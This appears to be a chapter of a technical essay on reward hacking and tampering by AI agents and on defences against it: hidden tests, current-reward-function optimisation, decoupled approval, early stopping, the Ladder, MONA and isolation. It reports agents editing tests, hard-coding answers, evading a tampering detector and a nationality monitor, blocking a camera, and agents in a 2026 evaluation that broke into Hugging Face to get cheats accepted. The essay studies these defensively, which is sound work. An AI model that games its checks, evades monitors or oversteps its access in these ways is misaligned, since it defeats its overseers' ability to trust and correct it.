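Limiting file access restricts what the agent can see, and protecting the grader's files restricts what it can change. Each left more than half of the exploits in place. If each of the four defences had independently removed its own share of exploits, about 1.3% would have remained; the combination left slightly fewer. Unlike the other restrictions, checks on intermediate results repair the proxy, so forged work fails even if the agent can still produce it.

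Restricting access can lower the exploit rate without reducing the models' tendency to cheat, since an agent can't copy answers from a folder that has been removed. Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening as models learn to find subtler exploits.

Hiding the criteria may even encourage some hacking. In chains of tasks, exploit rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four and jumped at five. Step five is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they can't verify their own work. But longer chains also have more hidden checks, and chains of much smaller tasks showed a similar trend at lower rates without switching to hidden data at step five. Length probably explains at least part of the rise.

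### Does visible scoring code cause hacking?

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that o3 hacked far more often on its RE-Bench tasks than on its HCAST tasks. Agents can see the scoring code in RE-Bench but usually not in HCAST, and METR thought this was a large part of the reason.

But the two sets differ in other ways. RE-Bench has a few open-ended research problems in which an agent tries to improve a numerical score, for example by making a program faster. HCAST has many more tasks, most of them with a definite goal. Once an agent reaches a definite goal, it has nothing more to gain. A speed score can always improve, and an agent can raise it by interfering with the clock instead of making the program faster. Zhong and colleagues mention that o3 did this in METR's tests.

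Thaman's results suggest that the type of task matters even when access is the same. o3 exploited 14.5% of tasks that involved speeding up programs and 7.5% of data-pipeline tasks. RE-Bench is also small enough that a single heavily hacked task can raise its average.

METR's comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of visible scoring code. A direct test would run the same RE-Bench tasks with the code visible and with it hidden. Thaman's restriction on file access comes closer to this design, and the drop it produced, from 6.5% to 4.1%, is much smaller than the difference METR found.

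### What hiding costs

Tests also help honest programmers, since they show which behaviour must keep working and which names other code relies on. In an experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests on the same code. Letting them see the tests from earlier requests, but never those for the new feature, raised pass rates by four to five percentage points for both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.

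Some of the gain from seeing the tests came from protection against breaking old features. The rest came from names and conventions they revealed, which the next set of tests relied on. Hiding the tests therefore removes a useful programming aid, along with an advantage that has little to do with skill.

The same ambiguity arises when models can find answers online. The US standards agency NIST describes how Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models searching the web for answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of these benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Much of the drop probably occurred because models could no longer cheat, but some may have been using the site for legitimate information.

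### Scoring plans with today's reward function

Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors expect a capable enough agent to get around most attempts to isolate or encrypt its reward. They propose *current-reward-function optimisation*, which leaves the reward function changeable but removes the agent's gain from changing it.

1. The agent looks up the reward function in place now.
2. It predicts what would happen under several plans, including plans that change the reward function.
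3. It scores every predicted outcome with the function from step 1.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with whatever function is in place by then.

At step $k$, an ordinary agent chooses its plan to maximise the first of these sums, and the modified agent maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

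The only difference is that $\Theta_k$, the current reward function, replaces $\Theta_t$, the reward function at each future step. Suppose the coding agent considers changing the test's expected value for 2024 and leaving its leap-year function broken. The function would pass the altered test but fails the current one, so the plan scores 0, while a plan to write a correct leap-year rule scores 1. Changing the test therefore no longer affects the reward the agent uses to evaluate its plans.

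The method doesn't correct a reward function that is already wrong. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, where the settings at first favour rocks, the agent's response to the user's correction depends on how it predicts its own later choices. If it expects a correction to make it stop collecting rocks, it has a reason to avoid the user. If it plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later choices, it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek a correction. Neither agent has a reason to change the settings itself.

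Everitt and colleagues prove the second agent's indifference under two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward for a state must depend on that state, not on which function is installed. The first assumption fails if, for example, people can read the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate. An agent that cares only about today's goal may also do something that makes tomorrow's goal impossible.

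*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports a test in a version of the grid where the agent can push words that define the reward. There were more rocks than diamonds, so an ordinary agent soon learned to change the rule and collect rocks. The modified agent left the rule alone and collected many more diamonds, although the ordinary agent received more observed reward. The modified agent used separately trained estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds each action would yield, and it maximised whichever estimate the current rule selected, so if it changed the rule by accidentally pushing a word, it would start collecting rocks too.

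False inputs need a separate remedy, because the current reward function would still score a forged log as if it were real. Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to its sensor readings. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its lens would then get no reward for it, because the agent still believes that there is no diamond there. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, which is hard when they consist of activations in a neural network.

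The method also needs a reward function that the agent can apply to outcomes that haven't happened yet, such as a test suite rather than a customer's future opinion. For a coding agent, developers can get a similar result by scoring the work with a saved copy of the tests, as Zhong and colleagues did, but they must prevent the agent from accessing that copy.

### Feedback on an action the agent may not take

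Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, changed the training update instead. In their method, a supervisor rates how good an action would be, taking its later consequences into account. At each step:

1. The policy draws two actions independently, one to execute and one to ask about.
2. The agent executes the first action, which may interfere with the feedback channel.
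3. The supervisor rates the second action, and the rating reaches the agent through that channel.
4. The update makes the second action more or less likely, according to the rating received.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to any rating in transit. In ordinary training, the agent gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. With decoupled approval, if the agent chooses each action half the time, the button adds an average of 5 to every rating. The agent then receives an average of 6 when the supervisor is asked about working and 5 when the supervisor is asked about the button, so it learns to work.

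In general, let $k$ be the action in question, $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's rating of it in state $s$, and $c$ the distortion caused by the executed action. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr].$$

The distortion cancels because it does not depend on $k$ and the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. A constant added to every return cancels for the same reason.

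This proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount whichever action the question concerns. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the ratings given in response to questions about those same actions. For example, an agent that persuades a code reviewer that editing tests is good practice raises the rating for editing tests in particular.

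They tested the method in *REALab*, a 3D simulation that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the feedback briefly, while moving the other corrupts it until the end of the episode. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback was ever more than 10 away from the correct value.

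| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for agents trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. With Q-learning instead, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Even the agent with secure feedback disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so some of the remaining tampering was probably accidental.

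Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from training agents on approval, before decoupling was added. These agents looked only one step ahead, so they tampered when they came across a block but didn't go looking for one. The approval ratings came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained with secure access to the true reward. Human supervisors would have to make those judgments themselves, often without seeing the results of the actions they rated. The experiments took about 100 million simulated steps, far more than people could rate.

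Removing the gain from tampering can work better than adding a penalty, because an agent can learn to evade detection. The tampering detector caught nearly all the tampering by an agent that had trained without it. An agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks alternately in small steps, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

### Flaws that remain when tests are hidden

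Current-reward-function optimisation, decoupled approval and hiding the score all leave a flawed score uncorrected. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes the tests for 2023, 2024 and 2025 but is wrong about 2100, and an agent can write it without seeing the tests. Agents can also reason about hidden tests, and *The Verification Horizon* lists cases in which they chose their final code by thinking about those tests and how the grader would handle a submission.

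Hidden tests are still useful for checking work that agents have optimised against visible ones. In one *SpecBench* task, an agent builds a database. The visible tests check single features, such as selecting or grouping records, while the hidden tests combine these features as a real user would. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

That measure can also pick up honest mistakes because, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, code may pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without any hacking. They therefore had another model check whether the code copied test values or returned fixed answers. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which agents can easily hard-code answers or edit tests, found that hidden tests added very little to what a language-model judge detected in clear cases. Once developers train on hidden-test results or use them to choose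 between models, the hidden tests become part of the proxy.

### When agents seek the missing access

An agent may try to get access that its developers have withheld. The agents Gui tested searched for solutions even after Gui had removed them. In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had shared a message board without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to make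 the scorer accept their cheats.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked. They already had a way to produce undeserved successes but didn't know what the scorer would reject. Hiding the scoring code made information about it valuable, and the barriers around the agents were too weak to keep them from looking for that information elsewhere.

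The evidence about the agents' motive is limited because METR had to reconstruct that motive partly from transcripts, and 7% of those it examined were spoofs. There was also no comparison group of agents that could see the scoring code. Such agents might have left Hugging Face alone, or they might have used the code to get their cheats accepted sooner.

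## What happens when trials, feedback and planning horizon are limited

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had spent days trying to get their cheats past a scorer. Developers can limit this kind of persistence without changing what an agent can access. They can stop training early, release fewer or coarser scores, or reward each action only for its near-term results.

If training stops early, exploits are rewarded fewer times, so the run may end before a rare exploit becomes common. Stopping early can also help when there is no rare exploit, because optimizing a flawed proxy can raise true reward for a while before lowering it.

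### Why true reward rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains it geometrically, using visit counts to represent each policy as a point and each reward function as a direction. In a finite environment, the points for all policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies.

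Training on the proxy is roughly a walk through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the shape, the walk follows a straight line, and the true reward rises too if it and the proxy are less than 90 degrees apart. Eventually the walk reaches a face, which marks a limit on the policy, such as an action whose probability has fallen to zero. The walk then follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

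Suppose the two reward directions have length 1 and are 40 degrees apart. At first, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy return and cos 40°, or 0.77, to the true return. The walk then meets a face and turns by 60 degrees, after which the proxy return gains only cos 60°, or 0.5, per unit. If the turn is away from the true reward's direction, the walk is now 100 degrees from it, and the true return falls by 0.17 per unit. If the turn is towards it, the angle is only 20 degrees, and the true return rises by 0.94 per unit, faster than before.

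The true return can fall only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds 90 degrees minus the turn, so a turn of 60 degrees requires an angle of more than 30 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. The direction of travel therefore drifts further from the proxy's direction as training goes on, which raises the risk that the true return falls.

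They measured how common such falls are in small simulated environments, including grids and randomly generated decision problems, by pairing true rewards with proxies at various angles and optimising each proxy more and more strongly. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and the falls tended to be larger when the angle was wider. Stronger optimisation here means less randomness in the policy, so the results do not translate directly into a number of training steps.

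### Stopping at the turn

The geometry leads to a rule for when to stop. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the developer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward. Let $\lVert\hat R\rVert$ be the length of the proxy's direction, leaving out any part that no policy can affect. Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots$, and it should stop at the first $\pi_i$ for which

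$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert\hat R\rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance in visit counts. In the example, $\theta$ is 40 degrees and the right side is 0.64. The gain drops from 1 to 0.5 at the face, so training stops there. Karwowski and colleagues prove that no true reward within the angle $\theta$ can have fallen by that point. If the gains shrink steadily, as they do on the walk, the rule also picks the policy with the best worst-case true return of any on the path.

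The rule uses only the proxy and the angle, so it stops training whichever way the path turns. In the example, it avoids a loss of 0.17 per unit in one case and gives up a gain of 0.94 in the other. In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. Losses also varied a lot between runs. In the randomly generated problems, the mean loss was about 10%, but half of the runs lost almost nothing.

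In practice, the angle is hard to estimate. If the developer's estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, training stops sooner than it needs to. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from occasional resource-intensive checks of the true reward. They also outline a scheme for requesting a better proxy when the current one becomes too uncertain to follow. The visit counts are also hard to obtain for language models. A program can compute them for a grid, but a language model's states are all the texts it might have read or written so far, which are too many to enumerate.

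Early stopping also depends on the damage coming late in training. It offers little protection against a model that can already use the exploit when training begins, as GPT-4.1 could in the scenarios where it hacked in a single reply.

### How repeated scores leak a test set

Developers often compare many versions of a model on the same fixed test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this becomes unreliable. A test set gives a fair estimate of performance on new items as long as the model does not depend on it. Once a developer uses one version's score to decide what to try next (an *adaptive* choice), the next version depends on the test set, and its score may be too high.

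If the developer fixes all $k$ versions in advance, repetition does little harm. With $n$ test items, the probability that any of the scores is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n},$$

so the likely error grows only with $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. Adaptive choices can do far worse, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show with an attack on machine-learning competitions. A competitor must label $n$ items as 0 or 1 and knows nothing about them.

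1. The competitor submits $k$ random lists of labels and sees their scores.
2. The competitor keeps the lists that got at least half the labels right.
3. For each item, the competitor's final list uses the label that most of the kept lists gave it.

Each kept list matches the answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, although the competitor has learned nothing that would help with new items.

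The size of the effect is easy to work out for 4,000 items, using a normal approximation.

| Random lists submitted | Average score of the best single list | Average score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| 800 | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| 3,200 | 52.8% | 69.3% |

Every list would score about 50% on new items. Picking the best list raises the public score very little, even when there are thousands to choose from. With the vote, using sixteen times as many lists gives nearly four times the advantage over 50%. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The scoring method used by Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, greatly overstated the accuracy of the final list, which did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

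### What coarser and rarer scores buy

The damage depends on how much information the scores reveal. Dwork and colleagues bound it by counting the possible feedback histories. If the feedback so far amounts to $b$ yes-or-no answers, at most $2^b$ histories could have led to the next submission, so the chance of a misleading score is at most $2^b$ times what it would be for a submission fixed in advance.

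With 4,000 items, the formula above bounds the chance of an error over five percentage points at about 4 in a billion for a single fixed submission. The bound rises to about 4 in a million after ten pass/fail verdicts and 0.4% after 20. After 28, it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. An exact score on 4,000 items can take 4,001 values, so it carries about as much information as 12 verdicts, and the bound exceeds 100% after the third exact score. By this count, replacing exact scores with verdicts allows roughly twelve times as many rounds.

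Light rounding does almost nothing to prevent the attack. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but the attack provably works with any rounding finer than $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of items. For 4,000 items, that is 1.6 percentage points.

The Ladder, the method that gives Blum and Hardt's paper its name, releases scores rarely as well as coarsely. A participant sees a new score only if a submission beats that participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the old score stays up. If the margin is five percentage points, the score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions the participant makes. The rest of the history is a repetition of known scores, so a short description is enough to record all of it. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

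$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The proof leaves the constant unspecified, so this formula shows how fast the bound grows but not the exact error. With 4,000 items, going from 200 to 3,200 submissions raises the bound by about 6%, while $\sqrt{k/n}$ quadruples. Some growth is unavoidable, because no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

The Ladder does this well because it gives most submissions no score of their own. Methods that answer every question need more data. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an efficient method of that kind needs a test set that grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions.

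Dwork and colleagues offer a compromise called Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering. A developer can therefore ask a very large number of questions, provided few reveal overfitting.

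The Ladder's protection weakens if one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who gave each of a hundred agents its own scoreboard and let them share what they learned would create the same problem.

Ordinary competitors overfit much less than the attack does. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real Kaggle competition and found little overfitting. They suggest that people who use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect already following the Ladder's rule. An automated search that keeps whatever raises the score is more like the attack.

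All of these methods have a more basic limit, which is that they can't correct a wrong scoring rule. They keep a model's test score close to the score it would get on new items from the same source under the same rule. Some judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiment accepted a lone opening brace as a solution. They would accept it on new problems too, and the Ladder would accurately report a high score. Limited feedback therefore works against exploits that depend on particular test items, such as knowing that the leap-year tests use 2023, 2024 and 2025. It is also better suited to comparing versions than to reinforcement learning, where every rollout needs a reward.

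### Reinforcing one step at a time

A shorter horizon can remove the gain from an exploit even if the agent knows about the exploit and the proxy would reward it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method built on this idea, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA).

In state $s_t$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_t$ that maximises the first of these expressions, and MONA favours the action that maximises the second:

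$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and the approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. Developers can implement this by splitting each rollout into single steps before the update and leaving the rest of the training algorithm unchanged.

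Suppose the coding agent has to write tests for the calendar function before writing the function itself. It could test only 2021, 2022 and 2023. Those tests would be correct, but a function that always returns 28 would pass them. Ordinary training would reward the agent for writing easy tests because they led to a pass later. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests would depend only on the overseer's opinion of them.

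Farquhar and colleagues call this a *multi-step* hack, meaning that at least two of its steps are necessary. They use causal influence diagrams to prove that an agent under MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it does have an incentive to influence the approval of its present action.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

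In one environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After ordinary training, Gemini wrote easy tests and programs that passed them, but those programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on the separate tests. Gemini could already solve such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this affected how the model explored.

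In another environment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided, from the summary alone, whether to accept it. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

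The model given ordinary training scored above that level while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances with concern. Across the dataset, changing the nationality greatly reduced this model's score. The change made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

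The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. But the agent can use a box to block the camera's view and then push both in. This experiment used an exact planning algorithm instead of a language model and took the approval from the values of a policy that behaved as intended. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and stopped, but with a long horizon it blocked the camera.

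Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on this grid. With ordinary training, the networks learned to block the camera in two runs out of three. With MONA, they learned the intended behaviour, even when training began with a policy that always blocked the camera. Because that policy already had the exploit, MONA must have removed the reward for it, not just kept the agent from finding it.

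When Farquhar and colleagues made the camera harder to block, longer horizons became safe too. This fits the earlier calculation, in which tampering brings no net gain if preparing for it takes up too much of the horizon. But developers will seldom know how much preparation an exploit needs, so they have to choose the horizon cautiously. Shortening the horizon is also only a weak remedy for flawed proxies in general. In Karwowski and colleagues' random environments, true reward tended to fall less when later rewards counted for less, but the correlation was only 0.07.

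### What the overseer has to supply

MONA shifts responsibility for planning from the agent to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best policy if the overseer's approval matched the value of acting perfectly from then on. If the approval reflects how well a human expert would do from then on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent will not learn even a good plan if its early steps look useless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol and which top players first took for a blunder.

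For this reason, in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They expected developers to be able to notice and fix those systems' exploits.

The approval does not have to be perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added a lot of noise to it in the grid, the agent could still solve the task without hacking, given a suitable horizon. But the approval does have to be informative, and a follow-up paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), shows how hard that can be. Heath replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward.

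| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. The learned approval prevented hacking, but the agent could hardly push a box, so it mostly failed at the task and could hardly have blocked the camera either. Heath trained for only 1,536 steps in that run, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each set-up once. More training might produce the intended behaviour or bring the hacking back.

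An overseer who checks real outcomes can also undo the protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model again learned to hint at nationality, because the frozen copy responded to the summaries' tone. Asking better forecasters for help has a similar weakness. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hint, correctly predict a high score and raise the approval, without anyone pointing out that the summary breaks the rules.

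These limits do not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still hard-code the answers to its tests when it wrote the program. Africa and Ting's proof about tampering that carries no penalty also holds when only the next reward counts. Developers can make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one, but the overseer will still approve a step that fools it.

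An agent can still carry out a multi-step hack by chance. If the first step earns high reward by itself, MONA reinforces it, and the agent may then be in a position where the next step is rewarded too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim that MONA removes the incentive to set up a multi-step hack, not that it rules such hacks out.

### An isolated agent that plans for one episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) allows a longer horizon and relies on isolation instead of an overseer's foresight. The agent plans for a whole episode, during which it can interact only with a human operator in a sealed room. The operator sets tasks and gives rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent could try to use the operator to gain power in the outside world, but that power would come too late to affect any reward the agent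 plans for. Cohen's later argument about permanently securing a reward signal therefore does not apply to this agent.

The isolation has to be real, and the agent has to understand it. An agent might learn a model of the world that fits everything it has seen but makes its reward depend on events outside the room after the episode, which would give it a reason to influence those events. Cohen and his co-authors address this by giving less initial weight to models that need more memory. They assume that the dangerous models need more memory than a correct one, and that a correct model is among those the agent considers. Their proof concerns the long run, after the agent has had many episodes to discard wrong models, so it guarantees less about the early episodes.

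The agent can still influence the operator throughout the episode. In an hour-long episode, it could spend most of the time winning the operator's trust and then ask for the maximum reward. MONA would treat each message as a separate step and reinforce the early ones only if they earned immediate reward or approval. The two methods therefore protect against different things, and a developer could combine them.

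Current coding agents don't fit the sealed-room case well, because they often have internet access and work on software that other people use. The ExploitGym agents escaped their environment while the results still mattered to them.

### Short-horizon training and long-term aims

Both methods limit the rewards that training takes into account. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that short-horizon training reliably produces systems with short-term aims. A model with a long-term aim might behave well at every step because doing so served that aim for the time being. It would then earn the same rewards as a model that cared only about the present step, so the updates would not favour one over the other.

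Turner's objection that reward does not generally become a policy's goal supports the same conclusion, since it implies that training on immediate reward need not produce an agent that wants only immediate reward. In language models, short-sighted training can already lead to far-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues observe that models trained only to predict one token, or fragment of text, at a time learn to write coherent paragraphs. They also accept that a model whose developers have given it a certain character may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

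MONA undid the camera-blocking habit in one experiment, which is some evidence that short-horizon updates can remove behaviour that is no longer rewarded. But the policy was a small network that blocked the camera openly at every opportunity. We can't infer from this result what would happen to a model that behaved well during training while planning to behave differently later.

### How selection can restore the incentive

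Developers can reintroduce a long horizon without noticing if they train on single steps but select models by their results over many steps. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their simplest environment, an agent can give up some reward now for more at the next step.

Suppose this investment costs 0.5 points now and adds 1 point at the next step. An agent trained only on immediate reward should never invest, because each investment lowers its immediate reward. Yet an agent that always invests earns about 0.5 points more per step than one that never does. Suppose the developers then train ten such agents side by side, add up their scores every hundred steps, and replace the worst agents with copies of the best. An agent that happens to invest often will have a higher total and be copied more often.

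Krueger and his co-authors found that this kind of selection, known as population-based training, could make agents invest even though their learning algorithm ignored future reward. As in best-of-*n* sampling, no agent had to plan for this result. In a simulated recommendation system, the same selection increased how much the system changed its users.

The investment could equally be the first step of a hack. If developers train several coding agents with MONA and keep the one that passes the most tests over whole tasks, they favour any agent that happens to write easy tests early. The per-step training discourages this, so the outcome depends on whether the selection or the training has the stronger effect.

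Krueger et al. propose moving agents between copies of the environment during training, so that each agent inherits the consequences of another's actions. An investment then benefits a competitor, and selection no longer favours the agent that made it. This reduced the effect in their experiments. The method is harder to apply to coding tasks, where an agent needs its own earlier work to continue. Developers could instead select models by the same step-by-step approval used to train them, but they would then have to ignore whole-task results, which are usually what they most want to improve.
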